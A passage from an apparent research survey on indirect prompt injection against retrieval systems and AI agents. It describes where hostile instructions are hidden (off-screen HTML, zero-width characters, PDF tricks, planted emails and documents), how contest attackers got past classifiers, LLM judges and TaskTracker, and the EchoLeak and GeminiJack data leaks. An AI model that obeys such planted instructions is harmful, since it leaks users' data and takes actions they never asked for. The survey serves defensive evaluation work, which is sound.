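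With 500-character chunks, the planted text stayed intact about 80% of the time on average. Older, handwritten attacks did worse, mainly because the splitter cut them at their line breaks. Pasquini and colleagues describe 500 characters as the usual default, whereas De Stefano and colleagues took 1,000 from the documentation. Both groups worked in early 2024, so "default settings" can mean different things even in tests of the same framework from the same period.

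In a separate fixed-context test, models carried out the injected instruction 91% of the time on average, but the planted text appeared in a different context, so this rate can't be combined with the retrieval rate to give an end-to-end rate. The retrieval test also gave the planted paragraph little competition. For a test that retrieved k chunks, the corpus contained only that paragraph and k others, all on subjects unrelated to the question. An application with thousands of documents would usually contain more passages relevant to the question.

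*Neural Exec* shows that an instruction can get through a standard splitter and retriever intact. *Rag 'n Roll* shows how an application answers when its documents contain a false claim. Neither reports how often a default LangChain application retrieves an instruction and then obeys it.

Two other papers from 2024 attacked finished applications, though only as demonstrations. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024) describes successful attacks on ChatChat, a popular application built with LangChain, but its reported success rates, which stayed above 83% at different temperatures, come from tests in which the researchers gave the prompts directly to language models. In *Phantom* (2024), researchers attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that runs RAG on a user's own computer, in its default configuration. They added one document to the sample collection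 about gaming without knowing which retriever the program used. The retriever ranked the document first, and the model followed the document's instruction to answer with hostility towards a games console. This is good evidence that the attack can work end to end, but there are too few examples to estimate how often it would.

### Hidden text and document loaders

All these tests give the application text that is already readable. An attacker may instead hide an instruction on the page so that people don't notice it, and the loader then has to extract it before the application can use it.

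Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. They put instructions in five places where web pages can hold text that readers don't see, including image descriptions (alt text), labels for screen readers (ARIA), and text that the page's styling moves off the screen. They used their own pipeline instead of a framework, with open models from 2024, most of them small. Their prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text.

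| Where the instruction was | No defences | HTML sanitiser | Unicode clean-up | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

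Each clean-up step works only on the kinds of text it was made for. The sanitiser, which removes hidden elements and risky attributes from web pages, had no effect on invisible Unicode characters, and the Unicode step had almost no effect on hidden elements. "All defences" also requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The full set added little to the response time. Sanitising, the slower of the two clean-up steps, added about 3%.

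However, the rates don't isolate the effect of hiding text. About half of the pages contain visible versions of the instructions, and the published results for each type don't separate visible from hidden instructions. Visible commands, which removing hidden text won't stop, also accounted for 49% of the attacks that still worked after the defences.

Guo and Wei chose these five hiding places because text in them commonly survives extraction, so they assumed it would survive. They also included about 200 PDF and SVG files but give no separate result for them. Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested the loaders themselves in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*. They tried 19 ways of hiding or disguising text in Word, HTML and PDF files on five popular loaders, and report success in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. That figure measures success against loaders, not how often models gave the attacker's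 answer. Castagnaro and colleagues also report high success rates on six complete RAG systems.

Whether hidden text gets through depends heavily on the loader. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differs from the visible page on 16 PDF tools. Every kind worked on at least one tool, but which kinds worked varied by tool. The same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending on whether the file arrived through an API, a website or a cloud provider. Several of the 25 kinds change the order of the words or make the file's internal text disagree with the letters on the page. Because these hide no text, a filter that looks for hidden text would miss them. Liu and Ming used only harmless claims as test strings, so they measured exposure to altered text but didn't test whether a model would obey an instruction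 delivered this way.

Loaders also lose genuine text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten tools that extract text from Office files, selected partly because applications use them as default loaders. Together, they read 19 kinds of content that a person wouldn't see in the normal view, such as hidden slides, and dropped 12 kinds that a person would see. Two common tools for Word files skip headers, footers and footnotes. In one example, a manual gives its maximum safe pressure in the footer, and the model never receives it. This could help an attacker in a RAG system, because the loader may drop the sentence that contradicts a planted claim.

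A simple rule against hidden content would cause many false alarms. In a sample of real files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. But checking only the extracted text can miss attacks, because extraction removes the evidence that a sentence was invisible, tiny or off the page. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) studied this problem with 29,322 generated PDFs. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, missed many of the injected instructions. A detector that also used the structure of the PDF classified 95.9% of a balanced test set correctly. The files are artificial, one-page documents, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their detector would do as well on real ones. But a developer who adds a filter after a framework's loader, the easiest place to put one, gives it less information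 about the file.

### Defaults and deployments

Testing a framework's default configuration shows what can happen to a developer who follows the tutorial and adds nothing. There is fairly strong evidence that applications built this way can be made to give false facts. *Rag 'n Roll* found that one relevant document was enough to change a substantial minority of answers, and that no single setting fixed the problem without damaging the application. Such tests are also easy for others to repeat if the researchers record the framework's version, since its defaults can change.

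Company systems differ from the tutorial in ways that could move the rate in either direction. Access control limits who can add documents and which documents the system can retrieve for each employee. If only the finance department can edit the travel policy, an outsider has to get a document in another way, such as by email. *Rag 'n Roll* starts with the malicious document already in the database, so it can't measure the benefit of such controls. There is little other evidence on them. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that mainly plant material before retrieval, but only four on defences that mainly protect the knowledge base, for instance by checking a document's source before admitting it.

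Companies also write their own prompts. An instruction to ignore commands in documents may help, although models given this instruction in Guo and Wei's test still followed about a quarter of the planted commands. Filters on incoming files or outgoing answers could stop some attacks, but the default application has none.

Applications that use private data may be more vulnerable than the tests suggest, because the model did not learn the true answer in training and so cannot check a false one against it. Even the reworded questions in *Rag 'n Roll* were about public facts. A more realistic test for a company with private data would use documents that were not in any model's training data, along with the company's own loader, prompt and permissions.

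## Simulated services and attackers who adapt

A test pipeline can be realistic in every part and still make a system look safer than it is if all the attacks come from a fixed list. The result shows only how many of those texts worked on one try. A real attacker whose first email fails can write another, and the developer of a defence may have tuned it against the same published list. *PIArena* used an adaptive attacker to show how much persistence can matter, but its test did not include retrieval. A simulated service lets researchers study adaptive attackers in something closer to a product.

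### From fixed templates to prize contests

The simplest test attacker is a template, a standard wording into which researchers insert different requests. A benchmark can contain many attacks but use very few templates. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject* that WASP, a set of 84 attacks on agents that browse the web, uses only two. Other tests replay stored attacks that have already succeeded against some model. These are more varied than templates, but they also can't adapt to the system being tested.

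An automated adaptive attacker is usually a language model that revises the injected text after each failure. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Some organisers also pay prize money to people who can break a system. These contestants can invent kinds of attack that no template contains and spend weeks on a single defence.

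Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections in nine ways, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most of the nine benchmarks it examines cover a small part of the possible range, and all nine together leave 13% of the pairwise combinations of categories untested. When the researchers varied 40 cases from AgentDojo in these ways, some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

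### An email assistant in four levels

In *LLMail-Inject*, a public contest organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, entrants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. The assistant could read a user's mail and use a tool to send messages. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot later showed that an emailed injection can threaten a real product.

The contest had two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts. Each submission was an email to the simulated user. To win, a contestant had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user ever asking for it.

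| Level | What the user asks for | How the attacker's email reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always included, in last place |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a named project | Only if the retriever ranks it among the ten most relevant |
| 4 | Information about the quarterly budget | As in level 3; the assistant must also send out a profit forecast from another email |

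Levels 1 and 2 are fixed-context tests with a tool and defences added. Levels 3 and 4 require end-to-end success, because the retriever must select the attacker's email over others in the mailbox before the model can read it.

In the first phase, the organisers combined the four levels with two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defences to make 40 sub-levels. Three defences try to detect an attack. Prompt Shield is a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, the LLM judge is a language model instructed to look for injections, and TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed the model's task. The fourth defence, spotlighting, marks the emails so that the model can tell them from the user's request. The fifth combines the other four.

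Contestants knew how each level and defence worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. They couldn't read the assistant's replies either. After each submission, they learned whether the retriever had returned the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the address and message were correct. They could then try again without penalty.

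### From submission to success

Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded how far each of the 371,000 first-phase submissions got. The retriever returned about 362,000 of them, or 98%. This rate overstates how easy retrieval was, because it includes all the submissions to levels 1 and 2, where the email was always in the prompt. The roughly 9,000 misses all came from levels 3 and 4.

The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with emails that a detector had flagged, so the counts show what would have happened without the detector.

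| Outcome | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| The address was also correct | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| The message was also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Only the last 3,000 in the "Not flagged" column are end-to-end successes. Their share of all submissions is again a product of three probabilities:

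P(retrieved) × P(not flagged, given retrieved) × P(correct tool call, given not flagged) ≈ 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.017 ≈ 0.008

The assistant called the tool for about 11% of submissions, but fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. Most of the gap is due to detectors, which flagged 88% of the emails that produced exactly the message the attacker wanted. Most of the remaining tool calls had the wrong address or content. A test that treated any tool call as a success would have counted these failures as successes.

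Flagged emails were more than four times as likely as unflagged ones to make the assistant call the tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since wording forceful enough to make the model comply is also easier to detect. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Sub-levels with only spotlighting had no detector, so every submission to them counts as "not flagged", and spotlighting itself discourages tool calls.

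The success rate of under 1% doesn't measure how likely a serious attack is to work. Some contestants sent harmless emails to see how a defence would react. Others resubmitted slight variations of one idea hundreds of times, which lowers the rate without making the system any safer.

### Success by defence, level and model

For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated a team success rate, which is the share of teams that eventually solved a sub-level among those that attempted it. The table below compares this rate with two other measures from the first phase. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers ran the detectors on 25,323 stored emails that had made an assistant call the tool.

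| Defence | Teams that succeeded (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) | Average submissions before success (all levels) | Stored attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The results for the LLM judge show how much a static test can leave out. The judge detected 99.4% of the stored attacks, yet almost a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded. Most of the stored emails were not written to fool the judge, whereas the successful teams kept trying until one of theirs did. The judge still made the attack much harder, since successful teams needed on average over five times as many submissions as they did against the text classifier. That average excludes the teams that gave up, and the number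 of submissions varied enormously from team to team.

Retrieval added no consistent difficulty. Successful teams needed an average of 49 submissions against the text classifier at level 2, where the email was always in the prompt, and 46 at level 3, where the retriever had to find it. The average fell from 129 to 86 against TaskTracker but rose from 225 to 518 against the judge. Teams may have carried over what they had learned from easier levels. They also knew what the user would ask about, and the mailbox held only a small set of invented emails, so a planted email had little competition for the ten places in the results. Getting it into the results could be much harder in a mailbox with years of messages about the same project.

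Attacks on GPT-4o-mini did worst at level 1, which had the shortest prompt and put the attacker's email last. In BIPIA, however, Yi and colleagues had found that injected text worked best at the end of a document. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's training to prioritize the user's instructions is less effective in long prompts, which would fit the results of *LongPIBench*. Attacks on Phi-3 did worst at level 4, where the model also had to find a figure in another email.

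Phi-3 was the easier model to attack overall. One screenshot of the contest's leaderboard, apparently from the second phase, lists 23 teams that had beaten the text classifier on Phi-3 at level 1, and 6 that had beaten it on GPT-4o-mini. Phi-3's results with spotlighting are hard to interpret. Almost no attack worked in the longer prompts, but the model may simply have failed to process the unusual formatting, and if it couldn't understand the emails, most injections would fail too.

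### Stronger defences in the second phase

For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, added warnings to the system prompt, removed special formatting from the emails and blocked close paraphrases of earlier successes. No team then beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. It is unclear which change was responsible, because the organisers made them all at once. The second phase was also shorter. It used only levels 1 and 2, so the organisers never tested the strongest defences against attacks that also had to get through retrieval.

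The combined defences also flag genuine emails as attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors, with the contest's settings, on 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron archive. The judge flagged 5% of them, and 10% were flagged by at least one detector, a rate few companies would accept.

Contestants adapted too. The original text classifier detected 60% of the stored attacks from the first phase but only 42% of those from the second, while TaskTracker's detection rate rose from 76% to 90%. Over time, attacks become better at beating the defences they are written against, but a different defence may detect them more easily.

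### Replaying the attacks on other models

Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried the contest's attacks on four models that had not taken part. The results are much worse than those models' scores on older benchmarks:

| Model | Contest attacks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 0% (AlpacaFarm), 20% (AgentDojo), 22% (WASP) |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% | – |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% | Under 5% (AgentDojo and SEP) |
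| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% | At most 0.2% on agent benchmarks |

Meta SecAlign is the most striking case because its developers trained it specifically to resist injection. It evidently learned to resist the kind of attack in the older benchmarks far better than the attacks people invented for the contest, many of which read like ordinary business email.

These percentages need careful reading because the paper doesn't say exactly which emails were replayed against the models. For the detector experiment, it identifies the attacks as the emails that had triggered the tool, but for the model replay it refers only to "the *LLMail-Inject* dataset". The researchers are unlikely to have replayed the full dataset, which includes probes and failed attempts. Only 11% of first-phase submissions triggered the tool on the models they targeted, so a rate of 58% on GPT-4o with unchanged emails makes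 sense only if the researchers replayed mainly attacks that had worked before.

If so, the replay measures how well successful attacks transfer to another model, not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. SecAlign's 32% and the contest's success rate of under 1% therefore don't show that SecAlign is the weaker system. The replay also counted any unauthorised tool call as a success, whether or not a detector would have stopped the email. The comparison with older benchmarks is fairer because their designers chose attacks they hoped would work, but the tasks differ as well as the attacks.

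Another experiment gives an idea of how much the selection matters. The researchers had GPT-5.4 study successful attacks from the second phase and write 500 new ones, without testing or revising them. The new attacks succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2. An attacker who revised the failures would presumably do better, so neither figure is an upper limit.

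### How far the simulation resembles a real mailbox

*LLMail-Inject* is the closest of these tests to a complete attack on a retrieval system, because it has a search step, commercial-grade defences, a tool with visible consequences and hundreds of motivated attackers who couldn't see the model's output. But the simulated user makes only one fixed request per level, so contestants could tailor their emails to it. They could also learn exactly which stage of a defence stopped them, which real attackers rarely can. And the best teams could submit hundreds of emails, while a company might block a sender after a few suspicious messages.

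Other simplifications make the results too optimistic for the defender. The only harmful thing the assistant could do was send an email, whereas a product might also delete files or follow links. The attacks seem to carry over to other actions. When the researchers had a language model rewrite successful attack emails for new aims, GPT-4o uploaded a file in 28% of cases and deleted calendar entries in 45%. The original attacks succeeded in 37% of cases when placed in a data file for a simple coding agent.

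### A larger contest without retrieval

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, covers many more kinds of task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first round, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. The round had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as shopping or medical systems, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

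Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, just after the agent has received an email, file or web page. The contestant controls a marked portion of that content. The attacker's text is always in the model's input, so there is no retrieval step. Contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which harmful action they needed to cause. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing that anything had gone wrong. A user who receives a normal-looking summary may never check the log of what the agent did.

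Contestants made about 272,000 attempts against the 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a low rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Contestants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

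The rates average attempts by beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker working alone could do better. They are therefore not an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, although Dziemian and colleagues call them one because contestants had so much information. The organisers also had developers' filters turned off, which makes the models easier to attack than the products built on them.

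The contest shows more clearly than *LLMail-Inject* what happens when researchers replay successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of them and ran them on every model, leaving out the computer-use attacks for the four models that can't process images. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% in the contest to 45% in the replay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus 4.5. Attacks didn't always work again on the model they had originally beaten, which is a reason to distrust tests that run each attack only once.

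The model on which stored attacks were collected matters just as much. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who collects attacks on a weaker model and replays them on a stronger one could therefore measure a success rate of zero that is due more to the choice of attacks than to the stronger model's resistance.

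In one comparison, attacks succeeded less often in the more realistic scenarios. They worked in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents, whose conversations came from authentic transcripts, and in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, many of whose tools were simulated by a language model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the authentic transcripts resemble what the models saw in safety training. The two groups also differ in their tasks and harmful actions, so realism may not be the cause.

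The contest offers some related evidence on whether models act differently when they treat a situation as unreal. Its most widely successful family of attacks presented the exchange as a simulation, and close variants worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But the same text also claimed special authority over the model, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. The result doesn't show that models detected that the contest was a test, or that they would have behaved better in a real product.

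Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). With new scenarios and attacks, it should go out of date more slowly than a fixed benchmark.

### Developers' own results

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. Anthropic gives the most detail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for up to 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

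The main test for Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July 2026, is a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. TechFeed reports that it has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark whose attacks almost never succeeded against Claude models anymore.

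| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |

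The table shows why a rate means little without the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply 38% after ten and 99% after 100. They aren't independent, presumably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist nearly every attack. The single-attempt rate alone therefore greatly understates the danger from a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent exaggerates the danger.

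The success rate also depends on the kind of attack. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time across everything contestants tried in the Arena, 2.5% of the time for attacks that had already beaten some model there, and 4.7% of the time for attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong". Each rate describes a different attacker, so none of them is the model's true rate.

The results for Opus 4.6 vary even more with the task. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded in most cases when it operated a computer through its screen. Opus 5 seems to have improved on this weakness. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress against those attacks, but not enough to support the title's suggestion that the problem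 may be solved, because new contestants may bring attacks that the 129 scenarios don't contain.

Anthropic's other 2026 models also did well. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the June system card as giving a success rate of 0.41% for an adaptive attacker in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If that is a share of all attempts, the attacker succeeded an average of 0.8 times per scenario, which is less reassuring than the rate first appears. All of these results predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

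Later models might also do better on stored attacks partly because their developers have already seen similar ones. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that beat its own models in the Arena, so that the developer can make later models more robust. Those models may then resist similar attacks better than new ones. An adaptive attacker is a useful check on this, because it can switch to attacks that the model hasn't learned to recognise.

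OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The first figure implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That rate is comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5 only if the attacks, tasks and number of attempts were similar, which can't be determined from the percentages alone. OpenAI had said in July that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which was one of its reasons for building GPT-Red.

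A search found no comparable figure from Google for Gemini 4. The AI security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. If PromptArmor is right, Carbon's perfect scores elsewhere partly reflect tests that had become too easy. However, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others missed.

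None of these developers' figures includes a separate rate for retrieval. In the Arena, the model always received the attacker's text, and Anthropic's newer benchmark probably works the same way, since it covers the same three kinds of agent. For a company assistant that searches thousands of documents, such results are good evidence of how the model will respond to a planted instruction, but they don't measure how often it will receive one.

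## Live products and the open web

Developers publish injection rates for a model under test, but people use finished products, each with its own search, filters and permissions. Evidence about these products comes from researchers' attacks, vulnerabilities disclosed by security firms, and surveys of injected text in real pages and documents. Researchers' attacks show how a product behaved at the time, under the conditions they chose. A disclosure shows that someone got past all of a product's defences in a single attack. Surveys count the injections people have planted, but seldom show whether they worked.

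### Bing Chat and a mock assistant

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on mock applications and real products. The mock assistant ran on OpenAI's models and could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the assistant had no access to real websites. In this setting, an email could make the assistant forward that same email to the user's contacts, and an instruction saved in its notes could take effect again in a later session.

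The researchers then tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search assistant. Under injected instructions, it tried to coax users into giving their real names, directed them to a fake prize page and summarised search results wrongly. It often produced persuasive tactics that the instructions had not specified, which a mock-up with scripted replies could not have shown. Bing Chat also accepted some kinds of injected instructions that it blocked when a user typed them.

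Greshake and colleagues tested prompt injection on Bing Chat, but none of their malicious instructions had to appear in Bing's search results. They used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and they opened pages stored on their own computers, which kept the malicious text off the public web. An attack through an open page is realistic, since people do ask assistants about the page they are reading. But this setup guaranteed retrieval, so in that respect the test on a live product was no more realistic than a fixed-context test. Greshake and colleagues present their results as demonstrations and give no success rates.

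Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was possible but far less effective inside larger programs. Copilot uses proprietary rules to decide which pieces of code the model receives, so the researchers couldn't determine how feasible the attack would be in ordinary use.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's email and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could pass confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past Microsoft's injection detector and two further safeguards.

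Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. It affected a real product, but Aim Security's demonstration was the only known attack using the flaw.

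GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, is an even clearer case of an attack through retrieval. An attacker could share a document containing hidden instructions about a topic such as budgets. When an employee later asked the assistant for the company's budgets, it would retrieve the document and follow the instructions, SecurityWeek reports. Noma Security, which found the flaw, showed in a video how company data leaked. SC Media reports that Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025 and that the two companies had resolved it by November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Google updated the product but has not revealed the technical details of the fix.

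A later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, had a similar outcome but did not involve a planted document, so it should not be counted as evidence about document poisoning. The Next Web identifies it as SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis demonstrated. The victim had to click on a specially made link that contained the instructions, and Copilot could then disclose emails, calendar entries and files. In its advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates the flaw as critical, records no exploitation and states that it has already fully mitigated the problem. The advisory's technical description is a single sentence.

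EchoLeak and GeminiJack prove that the whole chain can succeed in a commercial product:

P(end-to-end success) > 0

A successful demonstration against a live product shows that an attack works on one version of the product, with one set of permissions and one kind of question from the user. It doesn't show whether the attack would work once in two attempts or once in two thousand. Researchers can revise a message until it works and then publish that version, and a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Severity scores, such as EchoLeak's 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak's 6.5, reflect how serious and how easy an attack would be, not how often it succeeds.

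The number of disclosures is no better as a measure of risk, because it depends on how many people look for flaws and on what companies choose to publish. Microsoft says it issued its 2026 advisory only for transparency, since customers had nothing to install. A company with a different policy could fix the same kind of flaw without telling anyone.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the tests

Researchers outside Microsoft cannot repeat the EchoLeak attack on the vulnerable version of Copilot, whereas they can check a LangChain result by installing the same version and running the test again. EchoLeak's entry in GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that the software runs only on the provider's machines. Once Microsoft had changed Copilot, outsiders had no vulnerable copy to test. A failed attempt now would show that the fix works against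 the attack, but not how reliable the attack used to be.

Even a current product is hard to study when its details are hidden. When an attack fails, the user gets the same harmless answer whether the retriever passed over the planted text, a filter removed it, or the model ignored it. Greshake and colleagues couldn't obtain a full description of Bing Chat. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's fix for GeminiJack removed a general weakness or blocked one route, because they don't have the details of the fix.

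The defences also keep changing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Two tests of the same product a month apart may therefore involve different systems. Ethical concerns also limit live testing, because text planted on the public web could affect strangers. Cui and colleagues did not test live chatbots for a similar reason.

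### Injected text on public web pages

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they examine text that other people have planted. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages and server responses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and then reviewed the matches. About half were something else, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The rest were 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

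The abstract gives this total alongside the 1.2 billion URLs that the researchers scanned, but not all the injections came from that scan. The URLs are from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which supplied 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The researchers found the rest by searching for the phrases directly on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Only the Common Crawl scan can support an estimate of how common injections are, and about one page in 124,000 contained one. The affected pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts, since one site can repeat the same text on thousands of pages.

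This figure doesn't measure how likely an assistant is to come across an injection. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which search engines presumably return more often than obscure ones. But someone who wants to influence answers about a product will try to get their page into searches for it.

Much of the injected text isn't an attack on the person using the assistant. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the archive. Across all the sources, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce rubbish. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. (An injection can have more than one aim.) Only 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a source or a job candidate, and 13 to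 extract secrets. Many of the people who wrote the injections are probably annoyed with companies that scrape their sites.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers a server sends with the page. Styling hid others in the main text, which brings the hidden share to about 87%. Whether hidden text reaches a model depends on how the application extracts text from the page, as the tests of document loaders also showed.

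Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the injections. They took 100 different injections, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each page. They checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

| Version of the page | Followed the injection | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
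| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest version, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Failed runs don't explain the difference. They occurred mainly because the longer versions exceeded some models' limits, and excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%. The rate for plain text may even understate compliance, because converting a page to plain text normally discards headers and comments, so some models may never have received an instruction placed there.

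Small models followed the injections in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%. With plain text, the rate for small models was 8%. The figure for closed models is uncertain because it comes from only two models, with five successful injections in 800 runs. In six cases, a model warned about the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

Khodayari and colleagues stress that they tested page summarisation, not an end-to-end attack on an agent. An agent has its own system prompt, tools and safeguards, which could make it more or less vulnerable. The experiment also didn't require any of the pages to be retrieved, and it doesn't show whether a model that followed an injected instruction in its summary would then take a harmful action.

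### Google's monitoring

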